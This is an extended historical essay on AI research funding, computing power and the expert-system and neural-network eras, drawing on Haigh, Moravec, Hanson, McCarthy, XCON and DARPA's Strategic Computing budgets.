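Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had a special interest group for AI called SIGART, which had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500, or one in every eleven ACM members. SIGART grew by about 19 per cent a year before the Lighthill report and about 23 per cent a year afterwards. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that mentions of "artificial intelligence" rose steadily through the 1970s in Google's Ngram tool, which counts phrases in a large collection of books.

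There were other signs of growth. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national AI association in 1979. AI also entered the ordinary computer science curriculum in the 1970s, according to Haigh's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*.

Haigh argues that the popular story reflects who told it. A few laboratories had received large DARPA grants with little paperwork, so they felt any tightening more than the many smaller sites that had never had such grants. Researchers and graduates of those few laboratories also gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

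SIGART's membership figures include people who were interested in AI but worked mainly in other fields, and they do not measure funding or results. They are also a poor guide to Britain, where the cut was deepest, because the ACM is mainly an American society. The number of people in a field can also lag behind funding by several years. In the 1960s, DARPA paid for a rapidly growing number of graduate students at the leading laboratories, and many of them took AI to other universities, so some of the growth after 1973 was probably a delayed result of the earlier boom.

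Funding may have fallen further in real terms than in dollars. American consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1973 and 1978, so a laboratory whose grant stayed level in dollars could afford far fewer people and machines by the end. If three times as many people were interested in the field, each also had a smaller chance of a grant.

The count of phrases in books is weaker evidence. In Haigh's own graph, mentions of AI stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, when DARPA was funding the field heavily, so we can't learn much about a funding bust from the count. Books that attacked AI also raised the count, and several came out in the 1970s.

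Haigh presents the two measures as a first step. They support his narrower claim that the AI community kept growing, but they don't show whether some of its members lost their funding. AI in Britain lost both funding and interest from about 1973 to 1983, which amounts to a winter, although some good work continued. The United States did not have a winter, but it had a cut in robotics, an eight-year gap in DARPA's large-scale speech funding, and stricter conditions on most other funding.

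### What the cuts delayed

British AI lost the most time. The introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues puts the loss of confidence among British academics and funders at almost a decade. In that time Britain trained and hired few AI researchers, and it entered the 1980s with a very small base on which to spend the Alvey money. By Sutherland's estimate of a seven-year lag, Britain was already behind in 1972, so the Lighthill report cannot account for the whole gap with America. A reasonable guess is that the report set British AI back by five to eight years. The effect on AI worldwide was much smaller, because the American effort was, by Michie's estimate, at least twenty times the size of the British one.

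The effect on robotics is harder to judge. Hand-eye machines were disappointing in every country before the cuts, and nobody built a general-purpose robot in the following decade, even with continued funding. Japan had just announced a £40 million programme on factory assembly, the more practical kind of work that Lighthill favoured. The cuts at Edinburgh and SRI broke up experienced teams and may have set back research on robot assembly by a few years, but they probably did not noticeably delay general-purpose robots.

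The cuts probably delayed speech recognition by one to three years. IBM kept working on the method that eventually succeeded, and affordable dictation had to wait for faster personal computers anyway. If universities had kept their DARPA money, they might have improved the method sooner, and shared test materials might have arrived before the mid-1980s. In the rest of American AI, the stricter funding conditions moved researchers towards applications, but no result clearly arrived late because of them.

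## Thirty years of AI on machines of the same power

The funding cuts of the 1970s ended some projects and redirected others. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought tight budgets had also held AI back by leaving researchers with weak computers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that the computer running a typical AI program stayed close to one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful.

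Calculation became cheaper throughout those years, but laboratories spent less and less on each machine, and the two changes cancelled out. These are Moravec's figures:

| Period | Typical AI machine | Rough price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Digital Equipment PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX minicomputer | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
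| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

By 1990 there was little point in buying a cheaper computer, so faster chips finally meant faster AI programs. Moravec estimated that the typical AI program ran at 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998. A later version of the chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, shows that speed doubling every year and reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

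The figure for 1990 is low for a well-equipped researcher. Moravec wrote in the same paper that widely available computers had reached 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s, and his own desk computer ran at 20 MIPS in 1992. Doubling every year from 1 MIPS in 1990 would have given only 4 MIPS by then.

Moravec blamed the stall largely on the loss of military money after the Vietnam War. That explanation only partly fits the 1970s, when DARPA's support for the three leading university laboratories hardly fell, and it does not fit the 1980s. Federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council, while the price of the typical machine fell about tenfold. Moravec accepted that funding had improved, but said there were now more research groups, with only modest sums for computers. The field was therefore buying cheap machines for more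 people during a boom.

### What one MIPS could do

Moravec used thirty years of work on computer vision to match tasks to the power they need:

- 1 MIPS is enough to follow a white line.
- 10 MIPS is enough to follow a complicated grey patch, as a guided missile does.
- 100 MIPS is enough to follow a road.
- 1,000 MIPS is enough for a rough three-dimensional picture of the surroundings.
- 10,000 MIPS is enough to find objects in a cluttered bin.

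A slower machine can sometimes do the same job if given more time. Programs running at 10 MIPS could find objects in a bin, but they took about an hour, which is too slow for a working robot.

Faster machines also changed researchers' methods. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were small and carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh many possible interpretations of an image, using more adjustable settings than a programmer could tune, so learning them worked better. Software for reading print changed in the same way. The good programs of the late 1980s relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS.

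Moravec had been making this argument since he was a graduate student at Stanford. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), he estimated that the human nervous system had about a million times the processing power of a PDP-10. He compared AI researchers to people trying to design a perfect aeroplane with too weak an engine, and wrote, "With enough power anything will fly."

### The cost of keeping up

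Suppose a laboratory paid $3 million for a 1 MIPS computer in the 1960s and $3,000 for one in 1990. Its spending per machine had fallen by a factor of 1,000. If it had gone on paying $3 million, it could have had about 1,000 MIPS in 1990, which is roughly what researchers got in 2000. The delay follows from the number of doublings:

delay = log₂(1,000) × 1 year ≈ 10 years

The answer is similar for earlier dates. A $1 million machine would have given researchers 10 MIPS in the early 1980s and 100 MIPS in the late 1980s. Personal computers reached those speeds in 1993 and 1997 (Moravec 1998, *Power and Presence*). The same chapter prices the machines of the mid-1960s at $10 million. Starting from that price would add a little under two years to the delay, but only the best-funded laboratories could have afforded such machines.

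In a later calculation, Moravec used 1,000 as a round number for the researchers in the field. Giving each a $3 million machine would have cost $3 billion, or $600 million a year if the machines lasted five years. All federal spending on AI in 1988, including salaries, was less than half that annual amount. Moravec had once hoped for money on this scale. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled thinking in 1974 that an effort like the Apollo moon programme could build a million-MIPS machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars.

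The estimated cost is lower if we account for researchers sharing computers in the 1970s. Moravec estimated in 1976 that sharing left each user with about a tenth of a PDP-10. Someone with a 1 MIPS workstation in the late 1980s therefore had about ten times as much computing power as a decade earlier, and the stall was less complete than the table suggests. If ten people shared a $3 million machine, the spending per person was $300,000. Spending the same amount per person in 1990 would have bought each researcher 100 MIPS, about seven years early, for $60 million a year, a little over a fifth of federal AI spending in 1988.

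The seven-year figure assumes that a computer costing 100 times as much is 100 times as useful, but Moravec's own experience suggests otherwise. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, which made the CM-2, a computer with thousands of small linked processors. He tried about half a dozen ways of running his robot mapping program on a CM-2 with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, the equivalent of two of his desk computers. Several AI laboratories had CM-2s and hardly used them. Researchers also built special computers for vision, but these typically took five years to become usable, and by then ordinary machines could do the same work for less.

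Ten years is therefore an upper limit, and it applies only to work held back by a lack of computing power, such as robot vision, speech recognition and the training of neural networks. A budget that funders might have approved would probably have brought such work forward by three to five years.

### Chess had the big machines

Computer chess was the best-known part of AI to escape the stall in computing power. Moravec listed IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel among its sponsors since 1960, and thought the winners got millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. Some of the chess programs ran on computers that Control Data and Cray were testing before shipping them to nuclear weapons laboratories.

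Other teams built hardware just for chess. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories designed a machine called Belle in the 1970s, and students at Carnegie Mellon used similar chips in Deep Thought. IBM's Deep Blue, a scaled-up Deep Thought, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, and a chess program on an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS for chess. The typical AI program in 1997 ran on a few hundred MIPS at most.

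Chess ratings rose steadily through the years when the rest of AI was supposedly frozen. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in strength. By this measure, a thousandfold cut in power would lower a program's rating by about 726 points. A player with a lead that large scores about 98 per cent of the possible points against the weaker player.

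The rule also roughly fits Moravec's history. In his account, chess programs improved from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. Seven tenfold steps at 242 points each come to about 1,700 of the 1,900 points gained. But programmers were improving their methods while machines got faster, and a correlation cannot fully separate the two effects, so the 88 per cent probably overstates hardware's share.

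Chess is good evidence that a subfield with plenty of computing power could keep improving through a funding bust. It is weaker evidence about the rest of AI, because chess programs can use extra power unusually directly, to search further ahead through moves that the rules define exactly. A faster computer would not have supplied the everyday knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought machine translation needed.

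### Hanson's objections

The journal that published Moravec's paper also printed an exchange about it. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, asked whether the pace of progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best computer available to anyone in the field. He objected that if the typical computer mattered, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers, and that if the best one mattered, Moravec had to show that it had stayed at 1 MIPS too.

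Moravec replied that hardly anyone in AI had access to a supercomputer. Most of the machines were in weapons laboratories or at the National Security Agency, and the few millions spent on AI over the decades would not have bought a serious one. He calculated that giving all the equipment to 1 per cent of the sites would have made their computers 100 times more powerful, an advantage of about seven years, but he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that those sites would still have ten times the power they had before, and asked whether Moravec would support such a plan.

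Moravec then made a small model, assuming that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the cost of computing halved every year, and that human-level AI needed 100 million MIPS. With 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations, the hardware would be ready in year 20. With 500 researchers and twice the power each, it would be ready in year 19, and with 125 researchers, in year 17. Ten researchers with a $10 million machine each would have enough power in year 14, but Moravec doubted that so few people could do enough trial and error by then. He wrote that many discoveries depended on luck, and that luck depended on "having enough lottery tickets".

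That answer weakens his original complaint. If AI needs many people trying many things, buying many cheap machines in the 1980s may have been a sensible use of the money. Hanson said the model still needed a function giving the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and any amount of computing power. Current forecasting models contain such functions. He added that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people as soon as the hardware became cheap enough.

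Later evidence on the best machines goes against Moravec. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the compute used to train well-known learning programs from 1959 to 2012. The compute doubled about every two years, which is roughly 30,000-fold over three decades, and the AI winters seem to have made little difference. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, and they cover only headline results.

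The two sets of figures can both be right, because OpenAI measured the total calculation in a training run, while Moravec measured the speed of computers. A five-week run does 840 times as much calculation as a one-hour run on the same computer. Moravec ran learning programs on a few dozen workstations for weeks over the holidays. A robot has to react at once, so slow machines held back robotics more than they held back research on learning.

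Hanson also questioned Moravec's examples of progress following computer speed, which came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by computing power, and had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Moravec answered that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought, and that most human intelligence needed both vast computing power and vast stores of knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster computers would help anyone collect that knowledge. Moravec gave no clear answer, but hoped that a commercial robot industry would do the work. Hanson's objection seems right about expert systems, whose builders spent much of their time extracting rules from human specialists.

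### McCarthy and the missing ideas

John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory and Moravec's adviser, thought AI was short of ideas. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought the computers of the day could probably achieve it if somebody programmed them well enough.

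McCarthy also argued that if Moravec knew how to solve vision by brute force, he should be able to demonstrate it on a single picture. Moravec had claimed in his 1976 essay that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the computing power to run them. By his estimates, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or nearly two days, to process one large picture as thoroughly as human vision does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on other work, and the laboratory's next machine would cut the job to about nine hours.

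This is a strong reply to the claim that the solutions were known, but it is less effective against Moravec's broader argument that people find solutions by trying many things and comparing the results. A researcher who waits two days for each picture can make fewer than 200 attempts in a year.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough. He thought chess programs used huge amounts of calculation to make up for a lack of understanding, and he compared them to fruit flies that geneticists had bred for racing when they should have been studying heredity.

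An experiment with chess software gives McCarthy some support. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested Stockfish 8, a strong modern program, at the speeds of older computers. The program matched Kasparov's rating at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a good personal computer in 1994. With better ideas, an ordinary desktop computer could have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. But the modern program's advantage shrank on still older machines, because very slow hardware can do little with any method. Stockfish's programmers also had much faster computers to work on, and might not have found the same ideas in 1994.

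Progress in vision and speech has since supported Moravec's argument for more computing power, because it came from learning programs that need far more calculation than any computer of the 1970s could supply. McCarthy had allowed for this in 1976, when he wrote that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase in power that Moravec wanted.

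## Expert systems and Lisp machines, 1980 to 1993

The AI boom of the 1980s was based on expert systems, which needed less computing power than vision or speech but a great deal of knowledge from human specialists. Governments in Japan, the United States and Britain increased their spending, large companies set up AI groups, and several firms sold computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Much of this business had collapsed by the early 1990s, although some expert systems kept working.

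### XCON and its rules

The most famous expert system of the decade checked orders for computers. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX machines as collections of parts, about 90 to a typical order, and customers often left out something the computer needed. DEC tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job, according to the university course notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon then built an expert system called R1, which became known as XCON.

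XCON had a database describing 420 parts, a working memory listing the facts of the current order, and a set of if-then rules. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) contains longer versions of the first two rules below. The last rule is invented.

- If the current task is assigning devices, and a dual-port disk drive has no controller, and two controllers of the right type are free, then connect the drive to both and record that each now has one device.
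- If the current task is placing circuit boards, and the next board connects terminals, and there are enough free slots for it, then change the current task to checking panel space.
- If the current task is checking panel space, and no cabinet has room, then add a cabinet to the order.

The program compares its rules with the working memory, carries out one rule that matches, and repeats. Each action changes the memory, so different rules match the next time. Once the rule about terminal boards has changed the current task to checking panel space, the rule about cabinets can apply. This method, forward chaining, works from the facts towards a conclusion. MYCIN, the medical program, worked backwards from a possible diagnosis to the evidence for it.

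In June 1980 XCON had 772 rules, of which 480 were about configuring computers and the rest were more general. An average order took 1,056 steps and two and a half minutes of computer time. At a typical step, any of three rules might come next, so a program that tried every sequence would have run into the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described. XCON avoided it because the conditions in its rules were nearly always exact enough to pick an acceptable next step. The one exception was finding a workable order for certain modules, which sometimes required trial and error.

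McDermott started work on XCON in December 1978 with five or six days of training and two manuals. After four months he had fewer than 200 rules about VAX computers, enough for the simplest orders. He spent the next four months asking DEC's specialists to find mistakes, and changed each faulty rule or split it in two. Late in 1979, six experts spent an hour or two on each of 50 test orders and found 12 errors in the program's knowledge. Once these were corrected, XCON handled all the orders properly, and DEC's factories began using it regularly in January 1980.

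DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. According to the course notes, the figure was lower, at $25 million, and XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. At roughly 12,000 orders a year, the savings would be about $2,000 to $3,300 an order, which is believable for machines of this size.

XCON was in use before most of the boom's money arrived. DEC had paid for its development, and DARPA had sponsored the research behind the programming language XCON was written in.

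### Governments and their budgets

In 1982 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build computers for AI, including some that people could talk to in ordinary language. Its researchers chose logic programming, the approach behind Prolog, and designed computers specifically for it. The project ended in 1992 without a commercial success.

Japan's programme had a larger effect on other governments. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who had led the work on DENDRAL and co-founded AI companies, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in television and motorcycles. He called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, and the European Communities started the ESPRIT research programme.

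DARPA responded with Strategic Computing, announced in 1983 with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. It pictured the programme as a pyramid, with better chips at the bottom, faster computers above them and machine intelligence at the top. The results were to be used in a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy, all of which were to rely on expert systems for reasoning.

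The programme did not receive its planned budget in any year from 1985 to 1988. The first two columns of figures below come from *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme, and the last comes from the National Research Council. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Strategic Computing, planned | Strategic Computing, received | Other federal AI research |
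|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 | 94 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 | 136 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 | 165 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 | 159 |

Over the four years, Strategic Computing received about three-quarters of its planned funding. Much of the 1985 shortfall came from moving research on a type of chip to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme.

Only a small part of the Strategic Computing budget paid for AI research as such. The programme's AI section received about $20 million in 1986, and DARPA spent only $3.6 million on expert systems that year. The National Research Council's total for federal AI spending, which reached $274 million in 1988, seems to count all of Strategic Computing as AI. The 1986 total includes $116 million for the programme, which was its entire allocation that year, including chips and parallel computers. Without the programme, federal AI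 spending still rose from $57 million in 1984 to $159 million in 1988.

Cyc was the boldest project of the period. Douglas Lenat, formerly of Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, wanted to give a computer the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked, so that it could eventually read books and teach itself the rest. He estimated that writing this knowledge down would take about 2,000 person-years. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an industrial consortium formed to meet the Japanese challenge, funded the work. According to Communications of the ACM, Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but these are probably figures for the whole consortium. If 400 people had worked on Cyc, they would have done 2,000 person-years of work in five years, yet it was far from finished when it left MCC in 1994.

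### Companies, and a warning

Private investors followed the governments. Two companies that came out of MIT, including Symbolics, sold workstations with processors designed to run Lisp. Feigenbaum helped found three companies, and John McDermott founded another. Peter Hart, who left the oil services firm Schlumberger in 1983 to start an expert-system business, recalled that a new company seemed to appear every week.

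Many AI companies sold shells, which are expert systems with the rules taken out. A Stanford group had made the first well-known shell by removing the medical knowledge from MYCIN and keeping the part that applied the rules. A customer could in principle fill a shell with rules about insurance or machine repair, but needed a "knowledge engineer" to do it. The engineer interviewed specialists, turned their answers into rules, tested the rules on real cases and went back to the specialists when the program made mistakes.

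Some researchers were already worried. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the American AI association's 1984 meeting, where Drew McDermott described his worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse as "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", the Fifth Generation would go nowhere and every start-up would fail. He said some people already called this condition the "AI Winter", a phrase modelled on "nuclear winter", the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott did not think the scenario very likely, but he wanted researchers to act to prevent it.

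Roger Schank, also of Yale, told the panel that a DARPA representative had complained of having more research money than there were scientists to spend it. New scientists were hard to train because companies were offering large sums to anyone who would develop products instead. Schank also said that many of the new corporate AI groups employed people who had only read a book on the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint their companies, whose presidents would then complain to senior officials at the Department of Defense. The shortage of skilled people later made expert systems expensive to keep running.

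### Ordinary workstations replace Lisp machines

A Lisp program stores its instructions and data as lists of symbols. While it runs, the computer must keep checking what kind of item each symbol stands for and freeing memory the program no longer needs. Ordinary processors of the early 1980s did this slowly, so a special processor was worth paying for. But Sun and other makers of general workstations improved their machines quickly, and by the late 1980s a Sun cost about $10,000. Software companies such as Lucid sold versions of Lisp for these computers.

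Sellers of Lisp products realised in 1987 and 1988 that very few companies would buy their tools, according to Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter's annual survey. Lisp workstations from Symbolics and Texas Instruments still made up about 20 per cent of the hardware that American companies used for expert systems, but customers had bought most of them before 1989. Sun had sold about 60 per cent of the Unix workstations used for expert systems. Texas Instruments had stopped training its staff on its own expert-system tool and was teaching them a rival's instead.

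This part of the bust ruined investors but probably did little harm to research, because people could run Lisp on cheaper computers and DARPA helped spread a standard version, Common Lisp, to universities and industry.

### The cost of keeping rules correct

DEC kept changing its products, so XCON's rules had to change too. DEC estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the program's product knowledge changed every year, according to Wright (1993), who described a later configuration system at AT&T. XCON had as many as 6,000 rules, so this could mean changing 2,400 to 3,000 a year, or about ten every working day. Each change could cause problems elsewhere in the program, because any rule might apply whenever its conditions matched the working memory.

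By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and supporting software of its internal expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, together they cost about $6 million, less than a quarter of even the lower estimate of XCON's savings. But a company that hoped to save $1 million a year would have spent all of it on ten such specialists, and the boom had driven up their wages.

A program made only of simple rules also cannot distinguish a definition from a cause, a statistical link or a coincidence, as two of MYCIN's developers pointed out (quoted in Fikes and Garvey, 2020, *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*). A rule linking fever to infection has the same form whichever of these it expresses, so the program cannot identify when an exception is likely. John McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or working practice could make one useless.

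Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up by telephone on commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, companies had stopped using or abandoned most of them, and about a third were still thriving. That is a tolerable five-year survival rate for business software, but investors had expected far more. Wall Street had predicted a $4 billion market, and Gill reports that the actual market was about a tenth of that size.

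The sales of tools for building expert systems show the same gap between forecasts and results. These are Cutter Information Corp.'s estimates for the United States, which it admitted came from a "less than scientific" method:

| Type of tool | 1988 sales | 1989 forecast | 1989 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| For personal computers and workstations, mostly $5,000 to $8,000 | 3,500 copies, $23.5 million | 7,000 copies | 4,500 copies, $30 million |
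| For mainframes | 175 copies, $11 million | 400 copies, $25 million | 237 copies, $22 million |

Together these sales rose by half, from $34.5 million to about $52 million, in a year that histories usually place inside the AI winter. Customers were moving to software that worked with the computers and databases they already had. Many vendors had built their businesses for a much larger market, and several closed. In the newsletter's view, users were growing more confident, and it predicted that 1991 and 1992 would be better still.

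A survey of British organisations, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that they used the technology very little, and often in routine roles.

### DARPA changes its priorities

The cuts to Strategic Computing in 1986 had little to do with AI. Congress reduced funding for military research, and then the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, a law to balance the federal budget, forced automatic cuts across the government. Between January and July, the budget of DARPA's computing offices fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million. The AI section lost less than a tenth of its budget and had more money in 1987 than before the cut. Funding for research on parallel computers, which do many calculations at once, fell much more, though the missile defence programme replaced some of it.

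Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office late in 1987, and the change hurt AI. Schwartz thought DARPA had too little money to force a technology forward. He compared a good funder to a surfer who waits for a promising wave, and AI did not look promising to him. He believed it was possible in principle, but that computers were too slow and existing methods did not scale up. He said more spending could not fix that, because "you are not going to row to the moon" however many oarsmen you put in the boat.

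Schwartz visited laboratories and asked them to justify their grants. After a half-hour presentation at Carnegie Mellon on three years of progress, he said he saw no new ideas. DARPA's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and its spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. But Schwartz increased funding for speech recognition and began funding neural networks, which most AI textbooks of the 1980s had ignored.

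DARPA abandoned the Autonomous Land Vehicle at the end of 1987. The vehicle had passed its obstacle-avoidance tests that year, but the Army had never been interested in it. Work on self-driving vehicles continued because DARPA kept funding Carnegie Mellon's own vehicle, Navlab, and Schwartz increased its budget. The earlier cuts had already limited the Navlab team to one vehicle instead of the five it had planned.

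DARPA's managers then wrote a plan for a second phase that moved "machine intelligence" from its own place in the pyramid into "software", according to Salisbury's *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020). They never released the plan. DARPA stopped mentioning Strategic Computing to Congress after 1988 and shifted its attention to high-performance computing for scientific calculation.

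Expert-system companies began closing in 1987, when federal AI spending was near its peak and before Schwartz's cuts took effect. The loss of DARPA's money therefore cannot have started the commercial bust, although it may have deepened it. The weak results also came before the cuts. Saul Amarel, who ran the computing office before Schwartz and spent two years defending its budget, had doubted since 1985 that anyone could build the general-purpose AI systems the programme had promised.

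### Why relational databases kept their customers

Relational databases reached the market in the same years as expert systems and had a similar early history. Researchers doubted both ideas at first, university and company laboratories built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close links to universities sold the results. Relational databases became standard in large companies, and Oracle, a database firm, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

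Communications of the ACM attributes the difference to the skills that expert systems required. XCON, for example, had a database of parts that was easy to update. When DEC introduced a new disk drive, someone could add an entry with its size, power needs and other details. But the drive could also affect rules about cables, cabinets and controllers, and only a trained person could change those safely. A company with an ordinary database nearly always needs only the easy kind of update.

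Demand was different too. Every large company already kept records of customers, stock and wages, but few had a problem like DEC's, which involved thousands of similar decisions a year, specialists who could explain what they did, and expensive mistakes. Better funding would not have created more problems of that kind.

### South Korea, and survival under other names

AI funding and publications rose steadily in South Korea during the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the AI winter seems to have followed decisions by American and British funders more than a worldwide loss of faith in the field. South Korea's growth does not show that expert systems would have done better elsewhere with more money, since the Korean money may have gone to other work.

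Publications about expert systems in business also kept appearing. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, and 97 per cent of the papers had come out since 1986. Those dates are weak evidence of growth, because papers lag behind projects by a few years and companies prefer to write about their successes. According to a review that the National Research Council cites, more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use by the later 1990s, and the North American market was worth about $250 million a year.

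Much of the technology continued under a new name. The expert-system shells of the 1980s are now called "rules engines", according to *AI memories*, a post on the industry blog Software Memories. Trilogy, whose co-founder had learned about XCON as a student at Stanford, sold configuration software to other manufacturers. Gensym, founded by an MIT graduate in 1986, built a substantial business on a tool for making intelligent systems. Lisp also influenced Java, which likewise recovers unused memory automatically.

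### Would more money have saved the approach?

Some people inside Strategic Computing blamed the budget cuts for its failure to achieve more, and they had a reasonable case on computing power. The vehicle and battle management projects did not get the expected parallel computers, and fewer researchers could write software for such machines. With another $140 million, enough to meet the plan for 1985 to 1988, the vehicle might have driven faster over more difficult ground.

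The case that funding limited progress is much weaker for expert systems. Their research budget grew until 1988, and the software needed little computing power. Several projects worked well within narrow limits. By 1987 a system for the Navy could do in 90 minutes work that took the Pacific Fleet's staff 15 hours. DARPA wanted a general expert system that people could easily adapt from one task to another, but the programme failed to produce one. DEC had money, a large staff and a profitable expert system, XCON, and it still found the system harder to change every year.

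Cyc is the closest thing to a test of whether longer funding would have helped expert systems. It outlived the bust, moved to a private company in 1994 and eventually reached 30 million rules, about 5,000 times as many as XCON. It never became able to read and learn without help, partly because building one consistent body of knowledge proved impossible. Cyc is only one project, and Lenat's team may have chosen a bad design, so the evidence is not conclusive. Still, decades of steady work did not remove the obstacle, so a few more years of government money for expert systems in general probably would not have done so either.

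More money would have kept some vendors in business and trained more specialists, which might have brought a few hundred useful systems into service a year or two earlier. The boom's funding had also drawn people away from research, as Schank complained at the time. Ten years earlier he had promised to solve problems that he now thought might take fifty years, and he saw fewer and fewer people working on them.

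## Neural networks from the perceptron to 2012

Jack Schwartz reduced DARPA's spending on expert systems in the late 1980s and began funding neural networks, which most AI researchers had abandoned twenty years earlier. Neural networks lost support twice before 2012, first in the 1960s and again in the 1990s, and recovered both times.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, and the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded the perceptron, presented it to the press in July 1958. A computer simulating the perceptron classified 100 squares by whether they were on the left or right of its field of view, and got 97 right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious.

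A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. After each error, a training rule shifts the weights slightly. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights solves a problem, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

For some problems no such weights exist. The simplest is "exclusive or", where the answer should be "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights a and b and a threshold t, a perceptron would have to meet four conditions:

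- With both inputs off, it must answer "no", so 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first input on, it must answer "yes", so a > t.
- With only the second input on, it must answer "yes", so b > t.
- With both inputs on, it must answer "no", so a + b ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b is greater than t and the fourth condition fails.

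A network with an extra layer of units between input and output can solve the problem, but nobody knew a reliable way to train one. Training requires calculating how much each of these hidden units contributed to an error in the output.

### The departures before 1969

Researchers knew about the perceptron's limits before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A review article had explained the "exclusive or" problem in 1961, and Rosenblatt published a list of 15 unsolved problems in 1962. The usual explanation for why funding stopped is that the book proved these limits. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, tested this explanation by interviewing the researchers and their funders.

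Two of the three main American groups had already left the field:

- At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group tried for years to train networks with two adjustable layers. It gave up in the mid-1960s and used its learning rule in electronic filters instead. Telephone engineers later used the same rule to cancel echoes and speed up modems.
- At SRI in California, Charles Rosen's group found by about 1966 that its money was running out and that each improvement was harder than the last. The group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it Lisp, then spent up to two years persuading ARPA to fund the robot Shakey.
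- At Cornell, Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons when he died in a boating accident in 1971. His last project, Tobermory, was supposed to see, hear and speak.

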